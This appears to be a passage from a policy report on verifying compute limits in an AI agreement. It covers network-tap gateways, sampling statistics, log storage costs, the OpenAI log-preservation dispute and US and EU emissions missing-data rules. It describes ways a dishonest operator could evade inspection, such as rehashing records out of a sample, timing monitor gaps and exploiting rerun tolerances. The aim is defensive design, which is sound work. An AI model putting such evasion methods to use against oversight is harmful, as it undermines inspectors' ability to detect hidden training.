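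Cankaya and colleagues propose such equipment in a June 2026 design. They would put a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, on every link between the data center and the outside world. The tap is part of a gateway that also removes places where data could be hidden. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, and forwards packets at fixed times so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

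The gateway hashes the traffic's contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. The operator stores the contents, and Cankaya and colleagues expect this storage to cost a negligible fraction of what a data center costs. Later, the inspectorate chooses a hash and the operator must produce the matching data. The data goes to a secure facility, where computers rerun the declared job and compare the results without showing the contents to inspectors. If the operator cannot produce the data, the hash still proves that something crossed the site's boundary at that time, so the gap is visible even if the operator's log never mentioned the job.

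Two rivals could use this gateway without trusting the same processor. Simple optical parts split the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the operator receives a copy of everything the inspectorate receives and can confirm that nothing else is leaving. When the gateway needs a random number, both sides commit to numbers of their own before revealing them, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

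The tap needs no changes to the chips, but it covers only traffic that enters or leaves the site. It is meant to make the results of a hidden training run very hard to take out without leaving a record, but it does not directly prevent the run. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other checks on how much computing takes place inside the site, such as compute accounting or further taps between the chips.

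The design is untested in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. They argue that engineers have already built the main parts for other purposes, including devices that rewrite traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and they estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. They also want cybersecurity and physical security specialists to try to defeat the design. Until that happens, the evidence for its reliability is mostly argument rather than testing.

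### How many records to check

The inspectorate does not have to check every hash. If a share p of the records is false or missing, and inspectors check k records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Each check has a probability of 1 − p of finding a good record, so the chance that all k checks find good records is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, that chance is about 4%, so the inspectorate has about a 96% chance of finding at least one bad record. Cankaya and colleagues use this example to show that the number of checks needed does not depend on the total traffic. A site with a billion records needs no more checks than a site with ten million, provided the share of bad records is the same.

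If only 0.01% of the records are bad, 3,200 checks have about a 27% chance of finding one, and the inspectorate needs about 32,000 for a 96% chance. The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a bad record. If half of the forgeries pass inspection, a p of 0.1% is in effect 0.05%, and the chance with 3,200 checks falls to about 80%.

Shavit's inspection numbers come from the same formula. Training a model with just under 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would occupy about 3.8% of an operator's 100,000 H100 chips. About 95% of those would hold a snapshot, so p is about 3.6%. Checking 62 chips then gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that took part, close to Shavit's figure of about 64 a month. *Part III* of a series on security devices for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies the formula to production. If a manufacturer's output includes 1,000 compromised devices and testers examine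 one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device.

To find omissions, the inspectorate has to draw its sample from a list that the operator did not write, because random checks of the operator's log can't select a missing entry. The hashes from the tap, the snapshots on the chips and the international directory of chip owners can all serve as this list. A numbered log can also serve, as long as the operator gave the job a number.

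By the same formula, checks are also likely to find missing records at honest operators. If an operator loses 0.1% of its records by accident, 3,200 checks will find about three missing records on average and have a 96% chance of finding at least one. One missing record in a large sample is therefore very weak evidence of guilt. The number of missing records matters more, as does whether they cluster around particular chips and dates.

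### Undeclared sites, compromised sensors and inexact reruns

These checks apply only to sites and chips the inspectorate knows about. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because such sites may be hard to find and several smaller ones could train a model together. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to make tracking plausible. Aarne and Petrie likewise want an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centers, with intelligence agencies looking for anything missing from it. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing to remain available, but think such a system could probably still govern the most powerful models.

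Sensors can also fail or fall under the operator's control. An inspectorate that relied on one compromised meter would see records that added up and have no reason to investigate. Baker and colleagues recommend simple designs that both sides examine, tamper-evident seals, and inspections of a random sample of devices. Comparing independent sources would also help, because a false reading from a server's meter is harder to maintain if it must also match the utility's bill and the traffic recorded at the network tap.

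The third weakness is that repeating a computation does not always give the same result. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these differences grow during training. The inspectorate therefore has to accept results that are slightly off, and a dishonest operator could try to exploit that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining weakness in their design by orders of magnitude.

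They also report that in 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large production model give identical results each time, apparently with little loss of speed. An exact rerun requires the operator to record the software versions, the arrangement of the chips, the random seeds and which queries the chips processed together. If an agreement relied on exact reruns, its retention schedule would have to include these details, because losing them could make an otherwise complete record impossible to verify.

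## Keeping the records affordable and confidential

Inspectors can rerun a job only if the operator has kept its inputs and outputs. At a large site, that can mean billions of customer conversations and thousands of copies of unfinished models. Operators can object that storing all this costs too much and, with better reason, that the files could expose trade secrets and private data.

### A year of chatbot output

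Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much storage their network-tap design would need in a deliberately bad case. They assume 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second all year, or 200 million tokens a second in total. The site sends each token to the customer separately, in a wrapper of about 200 bytes that also gives details such as the time and the model's name. The operator stores every wrapper for a year:

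2 × 10^8 tokens per second × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes

That is 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), or 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes each. At the early-2026 price of about €500 each, the disks would cost €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, which seems right, since the chips alone would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. If the inspectorate hashed every token separately, it would need another 200 petabytes to store the hashes.

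The €22.5 million covers only the disks, not the servers that hold them, replacements for failed disks, electricity, staff or a second copy. Electricity would add little, since at 10 watts each the disks would draw 0.45 megawatts, compared with about 140 for the chips and their cooling. The second copy matters more, because with only one copy every failed disk could create a gap in the records. Keeping two copies for 40 months, the longest period in the illustrative schedule for anything bulky, would require €150 million of disks, or 5–6% of the price of the chips. The figure of under 1% depends on keeping one copy for one year.

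The wrappers take up nearly all the space. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 fits into 3 bytes, so an operator that stored only the tokens would need about 19 petabytes for the year's output, but it would have to rebuild the wrappers character for character when the inspectorate asked. Cankaya and colleagues treat customers' prompts as negligible beside the wrappers, but the prompts would no longer be negligible if the wrappers weren't stored. If customers send 20 tokens for every token they receive, prompts and output together come to about 400 petabytes before compression.

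Baker and colleagues estimate that storing text adds little to the cost of running a model on it. In their example, a 70-billion-parameter model runs on an H100 rented for $2 an hour. The text is stored on a 2-terabyte drive that costs $90 and lasts a year, and the operator overwrites the data each month. Storage adds about 0.02% to the computing cost, an amount they describe as on the order of 0.01%.

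At the same rent, 100,000 chips would cost $1.75 billion a year, and the €22.5 million spent on disks would be between 1% and 2% of that. The two estimates differ mainly because Cankaya and colleagues store 200 bytes per token instead of 2, and keep them for a year instead of a month. Both estimates cover only text, and a site that produced video could need far more space.

### The cost of keeping checkpoints

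Neither estimate includes training checkpoints. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. Each checkpoint takes about 14 terabytes, or half of a €500 disk. The 2,160 checkpoints fill 30 petabytes and cost €540,000 to store, a little over 1% of the $43 million cost of the chips at $2 per chip-hour. Saving every ten minutes would raise the share to about 8%.

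| What the operator keeps | Volume | Disks for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| One year of output, each token in its wrapper | 1,260 petabytes | €22.5 million |
| One year of output, tokens only | 19 petabytes | €0.3 million |
| The same, plus 20 prompt tokens per output token | 400 petabytes | €7 million |
| Hourly checkpoints from one 90-day run | 30 petabytes | €0.5 million |

Hourly checkpoints would be a heavier burden on small projects. A 10-billion-parameter model training on eight chips would use €2.50 of disk space for every $16 of computing. An agreement could avoid this by setting the interval in chip-hours, for example one checkpoint per 10,000 chip-hours. The large run would still save one every hour, while most small runs would end before their first checkpoint was due and keep only the final model. But a longer interval makes inspection slower. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would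 need ten hours to rerun 10,000 chip-hours of training.

The training data is cheap to store by comparison. A text collection of 20 trillion tokens fits on three disks. Baker and colleagues point out that developers already have practical reasons to keep their training data, such as reusing it and finding errors.

### Storing less, or storing it elsewhere

Stored data is a risk even if no inspector opens it, because someone could steal or leak it. Baker and colleagues mention medical data and classified intelligence as examples. They suggest several ways to reduce the risk, and an agreement could combine them.

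Customers could keep their own data and submit it when the inspectorate asks. This would work better for a bank or a ministry, which has the staff to run an archive, than for an individual. The operator would then depend on its customers' records to account for its chips, so its contracts would have to specify what happens if a customer loses a file.

Small customers could be exempt and just declare that their use complied with the rules. A large violation would then require an impractical number of small customers to collude, and the inspectorate could check the identities of a few to confirm that they are small. But a small customer might not notice if the operator answered its queries with a smaller model than it declared. The operator could then use the saved chip-hours for hidden work, and the compute accounts would still balance.

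Baker and colleagues also suggest a short storage period, perhaps only days, especially when the inspectorate finds no discrepancies. This could work for customer conversations if inspectors checked them almost immediately, but operators would have to keep training transcripts longer because inspectors may first find traces of a slow run a year after it ends. Operators could encrypt the data they keep longer and store it in a secure building in the customer's own country. This protects the data from thieves and, to some extent, from foreign governments, but the data becomes unreadable if someone loses the key.

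The cheapest option is to keep only a random sample. The operator could store every record whose hash falls within a certain range, say one in 1,000. But if an incriminating record fell within the range, a dishonest operator could change one pixel of an image in it and rehash the record, repeating this until the hash fell outside. It is safer for the inspectorate to receive all the hashes first and then choose which records the operator must keep. Baker and colleagues warn that if the inspectorate chooses while the work is in progress, the operator could also manipulate the sample by changing what it does in response to each choice. The inspectorate could avoid this by choosing at the end of each day.

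If a site keeps only a sample of its records, the sample can reveal a widespread problem, but if a former employee reported a particular job two years later, that job's records would almost certainly be gone. Sampling therefore works better for customer conversations, which a site produces in very large numbers, than for training runs.

### Guessing a text from its hash

Under both sampling and customer storage, the inspectorate receives a hash of every record. Anyone who holds a hash can guess the text, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match. If each hash covers one token, the inspectorate needs only a table of 200,000 hashes to read the whole conversation.

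Longer texts take more guesses. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, which compute about 200 trillion hashes a second. They assume that only about 1,000 tokens are likely to follow any given token, so a text of n tokens has about 1,000^n plausible versions. The chip could try every version of a six-token text in 83 minutes, a seven-token text in 58 days, and a ten-token text in about 160 million years. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending customers at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over many messages.

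Length protects a record less when its text is predictable. A job record may be 100 words long, but if the only unknown is the number of chips, an attacker needs a few thousand guesses. A timestamp in the record adds little protection, because the inspectorate knows roughly when the hash arrived and can try every second around that time.

The usual remedy is a salt, a random number that the operator adds to each record before hashing it. A 16-byte salt has about 3 × 10^38 possible values to try for every guess at the text. The operator reveals the salt only when the inspectorate asks for the record, but has to store it as carefully as the record itself, because without the salt the record can't be matched to its hash and counts as a gap.

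### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Privacy law and customer contracts may require an operator to delete records that an agreement requires it to keep. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in 2025, when a US court ordered it to keep conversations it had promised to delete.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had still not said it would do so without an order. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete,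 even if a user had requested the deletion or privacy law might require it.

OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. It moved the logs to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. Those customers therefore had more privacy than people who deleted their chats.

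An AI agreement that only prohibited deletion would have the same weakness, since an operator could label any suspicious work as zero-retention. The agreement would have to require the operator to create a record for every customer, even if it contained only a hash and a token count. Zero-retention customers could keep the contents themselves.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved, but not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. This left the conflict with European privacy law unresolved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people cannot demand the erasure of data that EU or national law obliges a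 company to keep. An American court order is not such a law, but a treaty duty could become one if European states wrote it into their own legislation.

The publishers then asked to see some of the logs. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million.

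The dispute over whether the evidence was complete continued. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them into an unsearchable form (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also alleged that the deletions continued after the May order, that OpenAI replaced millions of the logs they had requested for the sample, and that it redacted the rest so heavily that they were unusable. They asked the court to find that complete logs would have shown substantial and systematic copying. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026).

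Whether or not the allegations are true, a duty only to keep the logs would leave room for similar disputes. If the inspectorate chose records by their hashes, the operator could not substitute others unnoticed. An agreement could also set a time limit for finding a record and provide for occasional requests to test whether the operator can meet it.

Redacting names is harder, because any change to a file changes its hash. The operator could hash each field of a record separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. It could then replace a customer's name with that field's hash and still prove that the rest of the record was unchanged. Names are easy to guess, so each field would need its own salt.

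### Who should hold the files

If the operator holds the files, as in Cankaya and colleagues' design, its trade secrets stay with it and there is no new archive for a spy to break into. But an operator asked for an incriminating file can destroy it, leaving the inspectorate with only the hash.

A third party, such as an archive in a neutral country, could refuse to delete anything. It would also hold the secrets of competing companies and rival states in one place, which would make it an obvious target. If the operator encrypts the files and keeps the only key, the archive cannot read them, but the operator can block an inspection by withholding the key.

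Splitting the key helps only partly. With secret sharing, the operator, the inspectorate and the archive could each hold one piece, and any two pieces would open a file. The operator could no longer block access alone, but the other two could read its files without its consent. Requiring all three pieces would protect the operator's secrets but let it block access again, so the parties have to decide whether they fear theft or obstruction more.

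Under a joint seal, the files stay in a locked room at the operator's site, and both sides attach seals that show whether anyone has opened it. Baker and colleagues describe a related practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read the logs of measuring devices on site while the facility's owner watches. The operator's home state could still seize the room or burn it down, but would have difficulty doing so secretly. Sealed rooms need regular visits, and new files have to enter without breaking the seal, perhaps over a one-way data cable.

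Different records suit different forms of custody. The operator could keep the main copy of everything, and a second copy of training transcripts and any files under a deletion hold could be kept under joint seal. Hashes and daily totals could go to a third party for their full ten-year retention period.

If an outside archive loses the only copy of a file, it would be unfair to hold the loss against the operator. Each transfer should therefore produce a signed receipt listing the files' hashes, so that the inspectorate can establish who had a file when it disappeared.

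## How emissions rules fill in missing measurements

Even when an inspectorate knows who lost a record, it still has to decide what to enter in the accounts for the hours the record covered. American power plants have had rules for this since the 1990s. Their owners must report emissions for every hour of operation, and when a monitor fails, they use a formula to fill in the missing figure. The figure is higher if the failure is long or the plant's monitors fail often.

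### Why every hour needs a figure

The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, limits the total sulfur dioxide that American power plants may emit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it as a market in which plants can trade allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. At the end of each year, every plant must hold enough allowances to cover what it emitted. Coal-fired plants have instruments in the chimney that measure the concentration of sulfur dioxide and the flow of gas. Multiplying the two gives the tons emitted each hour, and the yearly total is the number of allowances the plant owes.

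In U.S. cap-and-trade programs, each plant must surrender allowances for each ton of emissions it reports, so the program needs a complete record from every plant (Schreifels, 2012, *Emission monitoring, reporting, and verification (MRV) for U.S. cap and trade programs*). If a missing hour counted as zero, a plant could save allowances by switching off its monitor, and it would save the most in its dirtiest hours. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006), by EPA staff members Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, adds that the record has to include start-ups, shutdowns and times when pollution controls fail.

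Under the U.S. Code, if a plant has no emissions data for a period and its owner cannot provide other satisfactory information, EPA must apply a rebuttable presumption that the plant was "operating in an uncontrolled manner" throughout. The law left EPA to decide how to calculate the emissions, which it did in Part 75 of its regulations. For short gaps in data at well-run plants, the result is much milder than the wording of the law suggests.

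A plant must hold allowances for substituted tons just as it does for measured ones. If it has too few, it must pay a penalty, originally $2,000 a ton and since adjusted for inflation, and make up the shortfall the following year. Schakenbach and colleagues report that in 2004 the owners of four generating units paid about $1.4 million in penalties for 465 tons they had not covered. Allowances for those tons would have cost $139,500. The penalty is due automatically, so EPA generally does not have to go to court to collect it.

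A reading that the plant has on file can also count as missing. If a monitor fails a quality test, the plant must replace the affected readings with substitute values. Schakenbach and colleagues mention testing companies that made a mistake and told the plant only weeks later, leaving the plant to bear the cost.

### Measuring how reliable a monitor has been

The size of a substitute value depends partly on the monitor's past performance. EPA (2021), in one of its *Monitoring Insights* papers, defines this as the percent monitor availability. For a plant with enough operating history, it is

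availability = valid hours in the last 8,760 operating hours ÷ 8,760 × 100

The calculation covers 8,760 hours of operation, the number of hours in a year. Hours when the plant is shut down do not count, so the calculation for a plant that runs half the time goes back two years. It can go back at most three years, according to *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If a plant has run for fewer than 8,760 hours in those three years, the calculation uses only the hours it ran. Readings from a certified backup monitor count as valid, so a plant that uses one needs no substitute values.

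The main thresholds are 95%, 90% and 80%. A plant falls below them when it is missing measurements for more than 438, 876 and 1,752, respectively, of its last 8,760 operating hours. If the plant runs continuously, those hours equal about 18, 37 and 73 days.

EPA chose the thresholds using historical data on monitor reliability, according to Schakenbach and colleagues. An honest plant with ordinary equipment could therefore expect to stay in the mildest category.

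### The four tiers for sulfur dioxide

Section 75.33 of the regulations combines availability with the length of the outage. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out four tiers:

- At 95% availability or more, an outage of up to 24 hours takes the average of the readings from the hour before and the hour after. A longer outage takes either that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher. (The 90th percentile is the level that 90% of the readings did not exceed.)
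- From 90% to just under 95%, the average applies only to outages of up to 8 hours. Longer ones take the higher of the average and the 95th percentile.
- From 80% to just under 90%, every missing hour takes the highest reading from the last 720 valid hours, however short the outage.
- Below 80%, every missing hour takes the maximum potential concentration, an estimate of the worst the plant could emit with its fuel.

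In this invented example, the sulfur dioxide monitor fails at a coal plant without sulfur controls. The reading was 480 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before the outage and 520 ppm in the hour after, for an average of 500 ppm. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 560 ppm, the 95th percentile was 600 ppm and the maximum was 700 ppm. The maximum potential concentration is 1,000 ppm. At this plant's gas flow, every 100 ppm equals half a ton of sulfur dioxide an hour.

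| Availability | Value for a 6-hour outage | Value for a 12-hour outage | Value for a 30-hour outage | Tons counted for 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 ppm | 500 ppm | 560 ppm | 84 |
| 90% to under 95% | 500 ppm | 600 ppm | 600 ppm | 90 |
| 80% to under 90% | 700 ppm | 700 ppm | 700 ppm | 105 |
| Under 80% | 1,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 150 |

If the plant emitted 500 ppm throughout the 30 hours, it emitted 75 tons. With a reliable monitor, it has to cover 9 tons more than it emitted, which would cost $2,700 at the 2004 price of $300 a ton. With the least reliable monitor, it has to cover twice its actual emissions, which would cost an extra $22,500. The plant's owner can compare these sums with the price of a spare monitor.

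The value for a long outage applies to all of its hours, so a small delay in repairs can add many tons to the plant's counted emissions. In the top tier, 24 missing hours count as 60 tons, but 25 count as 70. The plant also has to recalculate its availability for every missing hour, so a long outage can push it into a lower tier. Starting from 95.5%, a plant whose older readings were all valid would fall below 95% after 44 missing hours. Those hours stay in the calculation for the next 8,760 hours of operation, or until they are three years old, and can raise the emissions counted for later outages.

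For nitrogen oxides and gas flow, missing readings are filled in from the previous 2,160 valid hours, in most cases using only hours when the plant ran at a similar load. A gap at full power is therefore filled with full-power readings, and readings from quieter hours do not lower the result. For oxygen, the rules substitute a low value instead of a high one, such as the 10th percentile instead of the 90th, because plants use the oxygen reading to calculate how much fuel they burned, and a lower reading gives a higher estimate.

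A new monitor has no history, so a plant starts with simpler rules. During the first 720 valid hours, the plant replaces missing sulfur dioxide readings with the average of the hours before and after the gap. If there are no earlier valid readings, it uses the maximum potential value.

The plant's own software does these calculations and can get them wrong. EPA's *Are your DAHS PMA Calculations Accurate?* (2021) asked plants to check them. EPA receives the hourly data every quarter and can run its own tests for substitution errors.

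### Plants that can show their controls were running

Many coal plants have scrubbers, which remove most of the sulfur dioxide before the gas leaves the chimney. If a scrubber breaks down, emissions can rise many times over. Readings from before and after a monitor outage would not show a breakdown that happened during it, so a plant could hide a breakdown by switching off its monitor for those hours.

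Section 75.34 therefore requires these plants, by default, to use the maximum potential concentration for any hour with no monitor reading and no proof that the scrubber was working, even if the monitor has an excellent record. A plant may instead use readings from a certified monitor on the gas entering the scrubber. To use the ordinary tiers, it must have recorded scrubber operating data for each missing hour, and the data must fall within the ranges in its quality plan. A responsible official must also certify that the scrubber was working properly. The eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* gives the full conditions.

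With this evidence, the lower two tiers become milder as well. Between 80% and 90% availability, the plant may use the highest reading from hours when the scrubber was working, instead of the highest reading overall. Below 80%, it may use the greater of two values: the maximum concentration expected with the scrubber running, or 1.25 times the highest reading taken with the scrubber running.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plant has a potential maximum of 1,000 ppm and an expected maximum of 90 ppm. In the last 720 valid hours, its highest reading was 80 ppm with the scrubber running and 900 ppm during one breakdown. At 85% availability, the scrubber data lower the substitute value from 1,000 ppm to 80 ppm. At 75% availability, they lower it to 100 ppm, the larger of 90 and 1.25 × 80. At 100 ppm and the same gas flow as before, a 30-hour outage counts as 15 tons instead of 150.

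EPA does not have to establish why the monitor failed in any of these cases. The plant knows in advance which second set of records will protect it, and must collect them before it knows whether it will need them. A plant can also ask EPA to approve a method for calculating its emissions from the scrubber data, but may use that method only while monitor availability is at least 90%.

### Conservative estimates in the European Union

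The EU's emissions trading system for greenhouse gases leaves more of the calculation to the plant and its national regulator. Most European plants calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel they burn rather than measuring them in the chimney. Under the EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation of 2018, a plant with missing data must use a conservative estimate, one that does not understate its emissions. If a gas meter fails for two weeks, for example, the plant could estimate its fuel use from the electricity it produced and add a safety margin. The plant either describes the method in its written procedures beforehand or asks the regulator to approve one. An independent verifier checks the annual report, including how the plant filled its gaps.

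For plants that do measure concentrations continuously, the regulation gives a formula:

substitute value = average concentration + 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. The plant normally calculates both figures over the whole reporting year. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 98% of them lie below the result.

The EU system does not cover sulfur dioxide, but if its formula were applied to the first invented plant, with an average of 500 ppm and a standard deviation of 50, it would assign 600 ppm to every missing hour. This is more than the American rules require for a 6-hour outage at a reliable plant, and much less than the 1,000 ppm they require for any outage at a very unreliable one. The EU formula has no tiers, so the margin above the average does not grow as failures accumulate.

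In Europe, the regulator deals with repeated or long monitoring failures. If a monitor is out of service for more than five days in a row, the plant must tell the regulator and propose improvements. If a plant submits no acceptable report for the year, the regulator makes its own conservative estimate of the emissions. This approach suits the variety of European plants, because a single formula would be absurd for some of them. But it depends on national regulators having enough staff to judge each method and being willing to reject a convenient one.

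### How often American plants need substitute values

Missing data are rare in the American program. *Substitute data in EPA CAMD's Power Sector Emissions Data* (EPA, 2021) examined about 181 million hourly values from 3,963 power plant units between 2015 and 2019. Plants used substitute values for 0.6% of them and measured the rest. The substituted share ranged from 0.2% for oxygen to 1.1% for gas flow, with sulfur dioxide at 0.9%.

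EPA also sorted the substitutes by how likely they were to overstate emissions. About 35% had a low risk, 22% a moderate risk and 42% a high risk. The high-risk group includes the maximum values, so a large part of the missing data came under the harsher rules. The paper does not break these cases down by cause, which could include a few badly run monitors, long breakdowns or missing evidence about pollution controls.

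Schakenbach and colleagues, who worked for the agency that ran the program, credit its incentives with a compliance rate of about 99% and count only nine enforcement cases over monitoring in ten years. They describe several incentives that took effect together, including automatic penalties and less frequent testing for accurate monitors. The figures fit the view that strict substitution for missing data keeps monitors running, but they do not separate its effect from that of the other incentives. A false reading that passed the quality checks would also count as measured data.

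### Outdoor air monitors and missing days

The rules for outdoor air are much more lenient. State and local governments run monitors to check whether an area meets federal air quality standards. Each monitor may typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, and EPA ignores the missing days when it judges whether the area complies. An area that fails must impose expensive controls on its industry. The government that runs the monitor often also forecasts air pollution, so it knows which days are likely to be bad.

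Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stop on those days. They began with a monitor in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge, and traffic backed up for days. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around the closure, its longest gap since it was installed a decade earlier. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

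Mu and colleagues compared the days around 21 pollution alerts in Jersey City between 2007 and 2014 with days further away. The monitor there normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days. That rate was 10 percentage points lower from three days before an alert to three days after, and about 29 points lower on the alert day and the day before. To check whether this could be chance, they assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced a difference as large as the real one.

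They then tested 1,359 outdoor monitors in 167 counties, covering six pollutants from 2004 to 2015. About 12% of the monitors had a statistically significant result, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Nearly all of the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts, and many of these were close together. In the Phoenix area, for example, 23 of 86 monitors had significant results. Suspicious patterns were more common in counties that had failed the federal standards. The other monitors, taken together, showed no drop in recording around alerts.

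EPA officials told Mu and colleagues that the gaps may be innocent, because agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance so that they are ready for high-pollution days. This could explain gaps before an alert, but it explains gaps on the day of the alert less well. Even if the officials are right, the missing days make the air look cleaner than it was. Mu and colleagues estimated that fine particles at the suspicious monitors exceeded the level of the annual standard on 23% of the missing days.

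Some outdoor air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air in those places was significantly worse on the days between readings. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to reduce pollution on days when it would be measured.

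Neither study examined the monitors in power plant chimneys. In an interview with Resources, Zou contrasted the outdoor monitors with the Acid Rain Program, where strict rules for substituting missing data give plants a strong reason not to skip readings. The comparison is plausible but inexact, because governments run the outdoor monitors, some of which need staff to change filters by hand, whereas a power plant's owner pays directly for its missing data.

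### How large the penalty has to be

Mu and colleagues also use a simple model to ask when someone who monitors their own pollution would report everything. In the model, the monitor's operator knows which days break the standard and chooses which readings to submit. It pays a fine that grows with reported violations, a penalty that grows with missing readings, and a cost c for each reading. It reports every day only if

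p<sub>m</sub>′(0) ≥ c + p<sub>v</sub>′(n<sub>v</sub>)

The left side is the extra penalty for the first missing reading. The right side is the cost of taking a reading plus the extra fine for reporting the last of the n<sub>v</sub> violations. A penalty that starts small and becomes severe only after many gaps fails this condition, because the operator can omit the readings from its worst few days for a small penalty.

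The two most lenient tiers of Part 75 have this weakness for short outages. Suppose the invented plant without a scrubber expects six hours of 900 ppm because it has to burn a batch of high-sulfur coal. With a working monitor, it would report 27 tons. If the monitor fails for exactly those hours and availability is at least 90%, the plant reports 500 ppm, or 15 tons, and saves 12 allowances. At 85% availability, it would report 21 tons and still save 6 allowances. Only below 80% would it report more than it emitted. At 95% availability, a plant could lose up to 438 hours of measurements a year in this way.

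In practice, the plant would face other risks. A responsible official must certify the data under threat of a fine or prison, and EPA staff choose plants to inspect using statistical tests they do not share with the industry. At plants with scrubbers, the separate rule removes the largest possible saving. Still, a plant that cheats carefully could exploit the averaging of short gaps, which is a concession to honest plants.

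One remedy is to estimate missing values from other sources. Mu and colleagues filled gaps in the outdoor data with readings from monitors up to 20 miles away, giving more weight to the nearest. These estimates explained 81% of the variation in fine particles but were available for only 39% of the missing readings. A second method, based on satellite observations and atmospheric modelling, covered every day. An accurate estimate removes most of the gain from a well-timed gap without overcharging an operator whose monitor really broke. But it gives the operator less reason to repair the monitor, since the operator would pay about as much for a gap as for a reading.

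A severe penalty for gaps can also lead people to falsify the readings. China transferred the operation of outdoor monitoring stations from local governments to companies chosen by the central government. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then bought significantly more from the companies that monitored them. After such purchases, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6% while satellite measurements did not change, according to their conference slides. A substitution rule has no effect on this manipulation, because the stations still report a figure for each hour.

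## Turning a gap into a presumed amount of compute

An AI agreement could also fill gaps with a formula. The result would be the number of operations a data center's chips could have performed while no record existed:

presumed FLOP = chips without records × peak operations per second × assumed utilisation × seconds missing

Utilisation here means the same as efficiency in compute accounting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula as one way to estimate the compute behind a model. For a gap in the records, the inspectorate would have to enter the chips' possible use instead of the actual use that a developer enters.

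Take a site with 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (989 trillion operations) per second, and assume 40% utilisation. One missing day comes to

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

and three missing days come to about 10^25 FLOP. Ten missing days at a site with 10,000 chips give the same result as one day here, because both are gaps of 2.4 million chip-hours.

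### Choosing the inputs

Published peak speeds need checking. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP per second, with an asterisk, in the 16-bit number format common in training. A footnote in an earlier NVIDIA datasheet (2024) explains that such figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips numbers set to zero, and that the speed is half as high without it. Ordinary training does not use the shortcut, so the right figure is 989, which the Commission also uses. Baker and colleagues would not always trust a manufacturer's figure, because the manufacturer could collude with an operator from the same country. The inspectorate could compare the chip with a known one or, for more precision, strip it layer by layer and scan it.

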